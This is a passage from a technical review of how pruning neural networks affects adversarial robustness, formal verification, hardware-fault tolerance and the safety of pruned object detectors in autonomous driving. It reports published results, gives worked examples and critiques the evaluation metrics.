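| 95% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 34.1% | 24.6% |

With 90% of the weights pruned, HYDRA beat magnitude pruning by less than two percentage points, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training. The choice of which weights to prune mattered much more at 99%.

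Sehwag and colleagues also took an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with no robust accuracy and removed half its weights, using the robust loss to choose which ones. They left the rest unchanged, yet robust accuracy rose to 43.5%. The goal used to score weights can therefore greatly change what a network does, even without retraining.

The losses were larger in two settings closer to practical use. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, removing 95% of ResNet-50's weights lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 21.4% and ordinary accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1%. Removing half of VGG-16's filters on CIFAR-10 reduced robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning.

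### Methods since HYDRA

Piras and colleagues counted 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness, but the papers on only nine of them had used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. They retested the methods whose code was available. For several, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower than the original papers reported, although the pruning ratios didn't always match exactly.

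The next table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They retrained HYDRA without the extra training images used in 2020, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | Robust accuracy before pruning | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Not given | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Magnitude, with a different ratio for each layer | Not given | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
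| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | Prunes during training | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |

HARP learns both which weights to remove and how much to remove from each layer, and it lost only four points with 99% of weights removed. Varying the pruning ratio across layers with a rule that takes little compute also helped magnitude pruning, which then outperformed several more complicated methods.

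The best pruning method depends on the size of the attack, ε. In tests, HARP did best against small changes, FlyingBird typically did best around 8/255, and HYDRA did best against larger changes. Filter pruning has also improved. TwinRep kept 44.3% robust accuracy after removing 90% of ResNet-18's filters.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to make learned scores more stable, because a tiny change in the scores can swap many weights in and out of the top *k*. It updates the scores with the same kind of sharpness-aware training that Ueno and colleagues used for weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of HYDRA and HARP by up to 1.3 points in the main comparison. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the results ranged from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 5. Heavy pruning still reduced robustness on the harder images of ImageNet, where HARP with the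 new method fell from 34.6% robust accuracy with 80% of ResNet-50's weights removed to 15.8% with 99% removed.

### Proving that no small change alters the answer

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, because another attack might succeed. Local robustness verification tries to prove, for one image *x* at a time, that no allowed change alters the network's answer *f*(*x*):

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f(x')=f(x)$$

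Such a proof must cover every possible *x'*. In networks that set negative activations to zero, each neuron is either on or off. Each on/off pattern is easy to check because the network then behaves like a weighted sum, but 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* that exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

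Verifiers save work by calculating bounds. They start with the allowed range of each pixel, then derive a range for each neuron and a lower bound on the margin between the network's answer and each other class. If every lower bound is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, a verifier can split the problem into cases, such as "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off", until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

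An invented example shows how pruning can make this easier. A network has one input, *x* = 1, which an attacker may change by up to 0.5. Two neurons both copy the input, so $h_1 = h_2 = x$, and the margin is

$$0.3+h_1-h_2.$$

The two neurons always cancel, so the real margin is always 0.3 and no attack can succeed. But a simple verifier that bounds the neurons separately uses only the fact that each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Its lower bound on the margin is 0.3 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.7, and because this is negative, the proof fails. If pruning removes both neurons, the same verifier can prove the margin of 0.3. The pruned network gives the same answers and is no more robust, but it is easier to verify. Modern verifiers use tighter bounds that would handle this case, but their bounds can become loose in a similar way in large networks.

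### Pruned networks for digits and Martian frost

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) tested how the pruning ratio affects verification. They trained ten small ResNet4 networks to recognise MNIST digits and another ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They used general pruning, removing between 10% and 80% of the weights in the convolutional layers by magnitude. They then retrained each network to a fixed accuracy, 99.4% on digits or 84% on frost, so differences in verification didn't come from large differences in accuracy.

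α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, had five minutes for each of 100 images per network. The table shows the average percentage of images with a proof, with the standard deviation over the ten networks.

| Convolutional weights removed | Digits, ε = 0.006 | Digits, ε = 0.008 | Frost, ε = 0.0003 | Frost, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 11.8 ± 13.1 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
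| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40% to 50% for digits and 70% to 80% for frost. The evidence for an improvement on digits is weak. At ε = 0.006, removing 40% of the weights raised the average by 2.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points if we treat the two groups of networks as independent. The 30-point fall after removing 80% is much clearer. For frost, the gain at 70% is about 2.4 standard errors at the smallest ε, but 70% was the best of eight ratios. At ε = 0.0008 and 0.0009, no pruned group had a higher average than the unpruned networks.

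Le and Cao don't explain why the results differ between datasets. One possible reason is that a frost detector has only two possible outputs, so the verifier has to rule out one alternative instead of nine. The frost tests also used perturbations about ten times smaller, and the frost networks were much less accurate. The experiment doesn't separate these factors.

The perturbations were tiny in both cases. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The common attack limit of 8/255 is about 35 times as large.

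### More robust, or easier to verify?

An image without a proof may have a harmful change, or the verifier may have run out of time. Le and Cao report only the number of proofs, so a higher share could mean either a more robust network or faster verification. They themselves suggest that fewer connections simplify the verifier's search. Counting counterexamples separately would help to tell these explanations apart, as in this invented case with 100 images:

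| Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time | Possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 8 | 15 | 77% to 92% |
| Pruned | 82 | 12 | 6 | 82% to 88% |

The pruned network is provably robust on a larger share of images than the original, but it also has more known failures, so its true robustness could be higher or lower. The larger proven share would still be useful to a regulator or an engineer who needs a proof.

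Sehwag and colleagues had found earlier that the effect also depends on network size. They used HYDRA to prune CIFAR-10 networks trained for verifiable robustness, with ε = 2/255, and measured the share of images that were both correctly classified and proved robust. With one training method, removing 90% of the weights raised this share from 47.7% to 49.6% in a larger network but lowered it from 46.8% to 41.0% in a smaller one. Removing 99% lowered it to 35.3% in the larger network and 24.9% in the smaller one.

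### A theorem from reinforcement learning

The title of Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, promises more than these experiments show. Their theorem is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards, and not about object recognition. The attacker alters what the agent observes. The theorem limits the reward that the agent can lose as a result:

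$$\text{loss of reward}\le\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon$$

The constants α and *c* depend on the task and on how the agent chooses actions. $\tilde L$ is the product of a measure of the size of each layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these measures, so it can't raise the limit. The proof assumes a feedforward network, activation functions whose rate of change is limited, and certain standard ways of choosing actions. It also assumes that the remaining weights don't change, and retraining them can raise the limit again.

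A lower limit doesn't guarantee a more robust network. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the output doesn't depend on the input because the two neurons cancel. Removing only the connection from $h_2$ makes the output change as fast as the input, yet $\tilde L$ falls from 2 to 1.4. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be loose and that a sharper one need not improve with pruning. The theorem also doesn't cover how well the agent performs. If pruning removes every weight, no attack can change the agent's behaviour, because that behaviour no longer depends on its observations.

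In one paper's experiments with simulated walking robots, moderate pruning often improved rewards under attack. For the walker2d robot, robustness rose at first but collapsed once pruning removed more than 50% of the weights. The paper's text gives 30% to 50% as the best range for this robot, but its results table lists 70% for magnitude pruning, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

### Weights that fail in hardware

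Hardware faults can also damage a network, even when its images are not attacked. In a stuck-at-zero fault, a stored weight permanently becomes zero, which amounts to random pruning without retraining. In August 2026, Dangarikar and Merkel tested how such faults interact with pruning and adversarial training. They simulated the faults in software on a network with three convolutional layers, using MNIST, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows results for adversarially trained networks, with attacks at ε = 0.3.

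| Weights pruned | Attacked images, no faults | Ordinary images, 40% of remaining weights faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

Pruning had little effect on robustness when there were no faults, and it didn't consistently make the networks more sensitive to faults. Adversarial training did make them more sensitive, noticeably so once more than 20% of the weights had failed. Results varied so much between runs that they indicate only the direction of these effects. The comparison also counts faults as a share of the weights left after pruning, so in a network that has lost 80% of its weights, a 40% fault rate affects only 8% of the original number.

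### What the proofs leave out

The image proofs cover only the tested images and changes within ε. They don't cover a sticker on a road sign or dense fog, which can change many pixels by far more than ε. They also don't show that the network's confidence is trustworthy, or that a vehicle will respond safely to the network's answer.

All the image experiments in this section kept every class. When pruning keeps only a subset of classes, deleting the other classes' outputs can't by itself make an image of a kept class less robust. This follows from the definition of the margin, because the image is robust if the correct logit stays above every other logit, and deleting outputs leaves fewer other logits. Removing units inside the network, however, can raise or lower the remaining logits.

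The definition that Le and Cao use leaves a more serious gap for out-of-task objects, because it requires the answer to stay the same but not to be correct. If a network without a "pedestrian" output classifies a pedestrian as a car by a wide margin, a verifier could prove that no allowed change to the image will alter that answer.

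## What happens when the pruned network is part of a detector or a vehicle?

The classifiers in the earlier sections give each image one label. An image from a car's camera contains several objects, and driving also requires knowing where they are. An object detector therefore draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. Unlike a classifier, it can fail by drawing no box around an object.

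### Boxes, thresholds and average precision

A detector proposes many boxes, and the system discards those below a confidence threshold. A remaining box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's labelled box enough. The overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it often has to reach 0.5. A box that matches no object is a false alarm, and an object with no matching box is a miss.

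A lower threshold finds more objects but lets through more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall at the *n*-th threshold. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector draws four boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far | Added to AP |
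|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The average precision is 0.69. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this number over all classes.

Average precision depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.69 if pruning lowered all four by 0.15. But a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then find two pedestrians instead of three. Engineers therefore need to check a pruned detector's recall at the threshold the car will use.

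### Weighting objects by danger

Average precision also counts every object of a class equally, wherever it is and however it moves. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose weighting each object by how likely it is to affect the car. They use its distance *d*, the closest distance *r* it will reach if neither changes speed or direction, and the time *t* until then. Each quantity gives a score between 0 and 1, for example

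$$\kappa_d=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right),$$

and the scores combine into one weight:

$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

If the object is moving away, $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ are zero. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, and the limits are 30 metres for *d*, 20 metres for *r* and 8 seconds for *t*. A pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side, and another car is 24 metres ahead and pulling away.

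| Object | $\kappa_d$ | $\kappa_r$ | $\kappa_t$ | Weight κ | Ordinary recall if missed | Safety-weighted recall if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 50% | 26% |
| Car driving away | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 50% | 74% |

Safety-weighted recall divides the total weight of the objects found by the total weight of all the objects present. If the detector misses a pedestrian with a weight of 1 but finds the other objects, whose weights total 0.36, the recall is 0.36/1.36, or 26%. A similar weighted precision penalises false alarms more when they would make the car brake.

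Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine unpruned detectors on finding cars in nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the car's true position, the weighted ranking of the detectors differed from the ordinary one in 567 of the 1,500 combinations of the three limits they tried. With a tolerance of four metres, it differed in 1,425. Engineers who choose between pruned detectors by average precision could therefore pick one that is worse at finding nearby cars.

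The weighted recall is also flawed because, for objects the detector finds, the numerator uses weights computed from the detector's estimates of position and speed. Suppose two objects each have a true weight of 0.5 and the detector misses one. If it overestimates the danger of the other and gives it a weight of 0.9, the recall is 90% instead of 50%.

The weights also don't account for what kind of object is at risk. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector has 100% precision and finds five of nine objects, but scores zero for safety because it misses a cyclist. Other measures are more closely tied to what the vehicle does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the speed a car loses to false alarms and the maximum braking a missed object would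 require. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its measure against collision rates in simulation. The studies of pruned detectors below use none of these measures.

### Pruned detectors in noise, bad weather and darkness

In an early study from Gdańsk, *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) tested general pruning on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. They gradually removed the smallest weights or filters during training, and trained each version five times on street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. They then applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the test images at medium strength. The table gives the mAP for filter pruning. Its lower half covers networks whose training images included random changes of colour, blur and noise.

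| Training images | Filters removed | Clear | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 35.2% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Unaltered | 30% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 13.4% | 13.5% |
| Unaltered | 70% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Altered | None | 36.7% | 19.4% | 12.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| Altered | 30% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 12.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
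| Altered | 70% | 32.4% | 10.3% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

When the detector was trained on unaltered images, removing 30% of its filters did not lower its score on clear images but lowered it by 1.8 points in simulated weather. When it was trained on altered images, only noise made the damage from heavy pruning clearly worse. Removing 70% of the filters then lowered the score by 9.1 points on noisy images, compared with 4.3 on clear ones. Noise was also the worst corruption for many pruned classifiers. In simulated weather, training mattered more than pruning, as the heavily pruned detector trained on altered images did better than the unpruned one trained without them.

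Cygert and Czyżewski also trained detectors on daytime images from another collection and tested them on nighttime images. With ordinary training, removing 70% of the filters reduced mAP from 46.8% to 43.1% by day and from 39.2% to 34.0% at night. They describe the two drops as comparable.

The averages hide large differences between classes. On BDD100K, a more varied collection of driving images, buses and trucks lost the most percentage points, while motorcycles, bicycles and riders lost the largest share of their original average precision:

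| Class | Unpruned | 70% of filters removed | 70% removed, rare classes weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40.8% | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| Bus | 41.7% | 33.9% | 36.9% |
| Truck | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.0% |
| Person | 31.8% | 26.6% | 27.6% |
| Rider | 25.6% | 19.3% | 22.2% |
| Bicycle | 22.1% | 16.3% | 18.5% |
| Motorcycle | 21.8% | 15.0% | 17.9% |

For the last column, the researchers gave mistakes on rare classes more weight in the training loss. This recovered about half of the drop for riders but only a fifth for people on foot. On Cityscapes, average precision for people fell much less, from 39.0% to 36.2%, so the size of the harm depends on the data as well as on pruning.

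Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, asked whether a network relies on the same parts of an image after pruning. They drew heat maps with a method closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation and computed the correlation between the maps from before and after pruning. A correlation of 1 means the maps have the same pattern. They applied three general methods for removing filters to a VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, and one of them, HRank, to the SSD detector.

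In one example from the detector, the correlation for a bird fell from 0.97 at a compression rate of 25% to 0.91 at 50%. For a person, it fell from 0.85 to 0.64 as the background began to contribute more. The correlations fell most clearly for large objects. A high correlation is reassuring only if the original network relied on the right parts of the image.

The calibration results were more favourable. The classifier's calibration error was 12.6% before pruning. At a compression rate of 50%, HRank reduced this error by 35% but lowered accuracy by about two points. At 70%, it reduced the error by 77%, but accuracy fell further. With the other two methods, calibration error rose quickly once accuracy started to fall, at a compression rate of about 25%. In the detector, 25% compression reduced calibration error by nearly 10% and accuracy by less than 1%. All of these tests used ordinary images.

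Calibration error is a weaker safety check for a detector than for a classifier, because it covers only the boxes that the detector draws. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore can't raise the error. This is clear from a recent test of unpruned detectors by Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. These are the results for YOLO11m, a fast detector that finds and classifies objects in one step:

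| Measure | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 68.2% | 31.7% |
| Recall for people | 55.2% | 36.2% |
| Calibration error | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The detector missed far more people at night, but its calibration error fell. The night images come from a different collection than the daytime ones, so differences in camera and location may explain some of the extra misses.

Some newer work on pruned detectors uses data from laser scanners, which measure a scene as a cloud of points. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared general pruning methods under simulated rain, snow and noise. The table shows average precision for cars with PointRCNN, one of their two detectors.

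| Version | Clean scans | Corrupted scans | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.7% | 61.0% | 48.0 ms |
| Original size, retrained with corrupted scans | 80.0% | 64.7% | 46.9 ms |
| Weights removed in rounds, with rewinding | 77.9% | 62.3% | 47.5 ms |
| Channels removed (Network Slimming) | 77.8% | 56.8% | 45.6 ms |
| Narrower network trained from scratch | 80.0% | 64.4% | 38.5 ms |

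The two pruned versions are equally accurate on clean scans but more than five points apart on corrupted ones. The ranking reversed with the other detector, SECOND, so the result doesn't favour either method in general. The narrower network, which also processes fewer scan points, was faster and more accurate than the pruned ones. But the versions differ in size, and the narrower network was trained with a special ordering of clean and corrupted scans.

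Pruning can also improve a detector without making it smaller. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses pruning to create varied copies of a detector and then combines them. In one configuration, this raised mAP in heavy fog from 17.3% to 19.2%.

### Letting the controlled vehicle set the limit

A different approach starts from the vehicle's behaviour and asks how much pruning it can tolerate. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization*, look for the smallest detector that keeps a measure of the vehicle's uncertainty within a chosen limit:

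$$\min_\theta\ \text{parameters}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta)\le D_{\text{safe}}$$

Here θ stands for the pruning method and ratio. The task guides only the choice of θ. Each of the ten methods compared ranks the parts of the network by its usual general criteria.

Their detector, YOLOv8, finds objects in camera images, and a simple formula estimates each object's distance from the size of its box. Pruning tends to make these estimates less accurate, but it also shortens the time per image, so the controller can correct the vehicle more often. The researchers calculate *D* from the average distance error and the time per image.

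They obtain *D* by reachability analysis, which computes every state the vehicle could be in after each step, given all the errors allowed. *D* is the largest distance between two such states at any step. An invented example shows how it limits pruning. Suppose a controller measures a car's distance from the centre of its lane, with an error of at most *E*, and steers back by half the measured distance. If the car's possible positions span a width $w_k$, the next step gives

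$$w_{k+1}=\tfrac12 w_k+E.$$

The width settles at 2*E*, where *E* is the error. If the width starts at 0.2 metres and the error is 0.1 metres, the width stays at 0.2 metres. If pruning raises the error to 0.3 metres, the width grows to 0.4 metres, then 0.5, and approaches 0.6. If the width is limited to 0.5 metres, engineers can prune only until the error reaches 0.25 metres.

Testing hundreds of pruning ratios in this way takes a long time, because each requires a new pruned network. Chen and colleagues test a few ratios and fit a curve, which they call a pruning scaling law, to predict *D* for the rest. They choose each new ratio to test where *D* changes quickly or where the tested ratios are far apart. The curve consists of straight segments and never falls as pruning increases, so they can read off the largest ratio that keeps *D* within the limit. Its predictions were off by 3% to 8%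 on average for ratios not used to fit it.

They tested the approach with images from KITTI, a standard collection of driving data, and two simulated vehicles. One is a tenth-scale car that should drive straight, and the other is a cruise control that should hold a set speed. For the small car, their searches returned these networks, whose sizes suggest that they come from one pruning method:

| Parameters left | Share of parameters removed | *D* |
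|---|---|---|
| 68.1 million | Less than 1% | 3.2 |
| 47.5 million | 30% | 14.5 |
| 47.0 million | 31% | 21.1 |
| 46.4 million | 32% | 26.1 |
| 45.3 million | 34% | 53.7 |

Between 30% and 34%, a small reduction in size nearly quadruples *D*. The pruning method affects *D* even more. With about 49 million parameters left, Network Slimming gave a *D* of 8.5, while the other nine methods gave values from 490 to 258,083.

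Such a steep curve leaves little room for prediction errors. In two cruise-control searches, the chosen network came within 0.5% of the limit, a margin much smaller than the curve's typical error, so engineers would need to recompute *D* for the network they choose. Once the curves existed, a search took 841 seconds, compared with 124,800 for trying every ratio and 2,683 for a binary search. But building the curves for the small car took another 5,577 seconds, so the method saves time over binary search only if engineers search several times.

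"Safe" here means that *D* is below a number the user chooses. Chen and colleagues explain that for the small car, *D* bounds the spread of its sideways positions, and a spread wider than the lane is unsafe. They give no unit for their results. If the unit is the metre, even their strictest feasible limit of 8 is more than twice the width of an ordinary road lane. The experiments therefore show that the search can meet a limit, but not that the limits would keep a car on the road.

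The worst-case calculation also depends on an average. The researchers count a missed object as a distance error of 100%, which prevents a detector from improving its score by missing difficult objects. But suppose it finds 99 objects with an error of 5% each and misses one pedestrian. The average error is

$$\frac{99\times 5\%+100\%}{100}=5.95\%.$$

Reachability analysis would then cover errors of about 6%, although the error for the pedestrian is 100%. The simulations also don't require either vehicle to brake for an object. The distance error represents errors in the vehicle's own position or speed, so a good result is weak evidence that the vehicle would avoid a collision.

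### Pruning one network for three driving tasks

In *Compressing Multi-Task Model for Autonomous Driving via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the driving tasks to choose which channels to remove. Their original network, RMT-PPAD, detects objects, marks where the car can drive and traces lane lines. The three tasks share most of the network, so a channel that one task hardly uses may be essential to another.

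For each task, the method computes a Taylor score for every channel and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. It then combines a channel's three scores with a smooth version of the minimum:

$$I_c=-\tau\,\ln\sum_t e^{-I_c^t/\tau},\qquad \tau=0.25$$

On its own, this can remove the wrong channel. A channel that scores 0.9 for detection and 0.05 for each of the other tasks gets −0.13, while one that scores 0.2 for all three gets −0.07, so the method would first remove the channel that detection needs.

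A second rule prevents this. It counts a channel as "safe" to remove only if its score is below 0.2 for every task. The rule also requires that either the channel's average score is below 0.2 or the tasks conflict over it, but this condition is always met when the first is, because an average can't exceed the highest score.

Conflict between tasks still affects the order of removal. The method compares the average gradients $g_c^t$ of each pair of tasks:

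$$P_c=\max\left(0,\,-\min_{t\ne t'}\frac{g_c^t\,g_c^{t'}}{|g_c^t||g_c^{t'}|+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The penalty $P_c$ is close to 1 if two of the three tasks would change the channel's activation in opposite directions, and 0 if all three agree. Because ε is only 10⁻¹², even a weak disagreement usually gets the full penalty. The method subtracts 0.2 × $P_c$ from the combined score and removes up to 40% of the channels in each eligible layer, starting with the lowest-scoring.

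Distillation then trains the pruned network to match the original's activations in six layers for each training image, while the network also learns the three tasks from the correct labels. Training lasts 125 passes through BDD100K.

| Measure | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34.3 million | 23.1 million |
| Images per second | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| Objects: recall | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| Objects: mAP | 84.9% | 83.1% |
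| Drivable area: overlap with correct area | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Lane lines: overlap with correct lines | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| Lane lines: pixel accuracy | 84.7% | 85.5% |

Nearly all of the loss was in object detection. Recall fell by 1.2 points, which raised the share of missed objects from 4.6% to 5.8%, an increase of about a quarter. Pruning didn't make the network noticeably faster on the desktop graphics processor used for the test, so the main benefit there is lower memory use.

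An experiment with 10,000 training images shows what each step contributes to detection:

| Version | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 78.3% |
| Pruned by Taylor scores | 82.5% | 65.2% |
| With the conflict penalty | 86.5% | 72.1% |
| With the penalty and distillation | 91.8% | 77.7% |

The conflict penalty clearly helped before distillation. Wang and colleagues didn't test distillation without the penalty, so it may matter less once the pruned network has learned from the original. The results for drivable area and lane lines hardly changed between versions, so an average over the three tasks would have hidden most of the damage to detection.

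### Weather, rare objects and unknown obstacles

The studies of pruned detectors cover few of the inputs on which errors could do the most harm:

| Study | Bad weather or darkness | Rare objects | Unknown obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygert and Czyżewski | Simulated weather, real night images | Rare classes | Not tested |
| Mantowksy and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | Simulated rain and snow | Not tested separately | Not tested |
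| Chen and colleagues | Not tested separately | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Example pictures only | Not tested | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues also left out objects that are partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image, arguing that closer objects usually block them from view and that the boxes around them are unreliable. But a child stepping out from behind a parked car is partly hidden at first, which is when early detection matters most. In one of the Gdańsk examples, the pruned detector missed a partly hidden motorcycle.

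Wang and colleagues show pictures from night, snow and rain, including one failure in which the pruned network misses a lane line at night. They don't report accuracy separately for these conditions.

A classifier without a "pedestrian" output has to label a pedestrian as something else, while a detector can treat the pedestrian as background and draw no box. If engineers prune a detector for cars and trucks and score it only on those classes, average precision counts a box that labels a pedestrian as a car as a false alarm, but doesn't penalize a missing box. It would therefore favour a detector that ignores pedestrians over one that mislabels them, even though a mislabelled box might at least make the vehicle brake.

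Marking the drivable area could back up object recognition, since a network might detect that something blocks the road without identifying it. The pruned network by Wang and colleagues kept almost all of its accuracy on this task. Researchers would need test images of obstacles such as fallen trees or lost loads to find out whether the network also leaves these out of the drivable area.

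## How can safety-relevant inputs be protected during pruning and checked afterwards?

Mitra and colleagues point out that most pruning methods use only accuracy as a guide, so they may not preserve other safety properties. Engineers who know which inputs are critical can give those images more weight in the importance score, limit how much pruning may harm each critical group, or keep the original network available on the device. They still have to test the pruned network, whichever option they choose.

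### More weight for critical images

An importance score is usually an average over the scoring set, so a group that makes up 5% of the images has 5% of the influence. Engineers can set that influence themselves. If $s_i^g$ is the average score of unit *i* on the images of group *g*, the weighted score is

$$S_i=\sum_g\lambda_g\,s_i^g,\qquad\sum_g\lambda_g=1.$$

The weight $\lambda_g$ replaces the group's share of the images. Adding more photographs of the group to the scoring set also raises the group's influence and adds variety.

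The earlier car example shows the effect. Its third unit, $h_3$, responds to upright figures and counts against "car". The table gives the Taylor scores on a typical car and on a pedestrian, followed by the weighted scores.

| Unit | Car | Pedestrian | Pedestrians weighted 5% | Pedestrians weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.114 | 0.080 |
| $h_2$ | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
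| $h_3$ | 0 | 0.172 | 0.009 | 0.086 |

A weight of 5% has the same effect as one pedestrian in twenty scoring images did earlier, so pruning removes $h_3$ first. Above a weight of about 8%, it removes $h_2$ first instead. The pruned network is the same size either way, so any loss of accuracy affects the inputs that depended on the removed unit.

Because the weights have to add up to one, the average weight per group shrinks as more critical groups are added. With 20 equally weighted groups, each has a weight of 5% again, and a unit that matters to only one of them can still score lowest. Taking each unit's highest score over all groups avoids this, but then more units get high scores, and a fixed pruning ratio still means removing some of them.

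Weighting also can't correct a Taylor score that underestimates the effect of a removal. Suppose another pedestrian activates $h_3$ at 4 instead of 2. The network is almost certain that this isn't a car, so the slope of the loss is close to zero and the Taylor score of $h_3$ falls to 0.007. Even with half of the total weight on this pedestrian, $h_3$ scores lowest, yet removing it would raise the car probability from 0.1% to 71%. A Taylor score can therefore be most misleading for the critical images that the original network handles best, so engineers also need to measure the loss after removal.

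### A separate limit for each group

Instead of choosing weights, engineers can state how much damage they will accept. Let $L_g(m)$ be the average loss on group *g*. With the mask *m* and the number of weights *k* from HYDRA's formula, the problem is

$$\min_m\;L(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert m\rVert_0\le k\quad\text{and}\quad L_g(m)-L_g(\text{original})\le u_g\;\text{ for every critical group }g.$$

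Here *L* is the average loss on all images and $u_g$ is the largest rise allowed for the group. A common way to solve such problems gives each group a penalty weight and adjusts it after every step:

$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_g+\eta\,(\Delta L_g-u_g)\bigr)$$

$\Delta L_g$ is the measured rise in the group's loss, and η sets how fast the weight changes. If the limit is 0.05, the loss has risen by 0.20 and η is 2, a weight of 1 becomes 1.3. The weight grows while the rise in loss is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Unlike the weights in the previous method, these don't have to add up to one.

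Sometimes no mask meets all the limits. Engineers then have to keep a larger network or accept more damage to some group, but they make that choice openly. HYDRA includes robustness in the quantity it minimises and sets no limit for any group. Chen and colleagues set a limit for the vehicle as a whole, so recognition of a rare kind of object can get worse without exceeding that limit.

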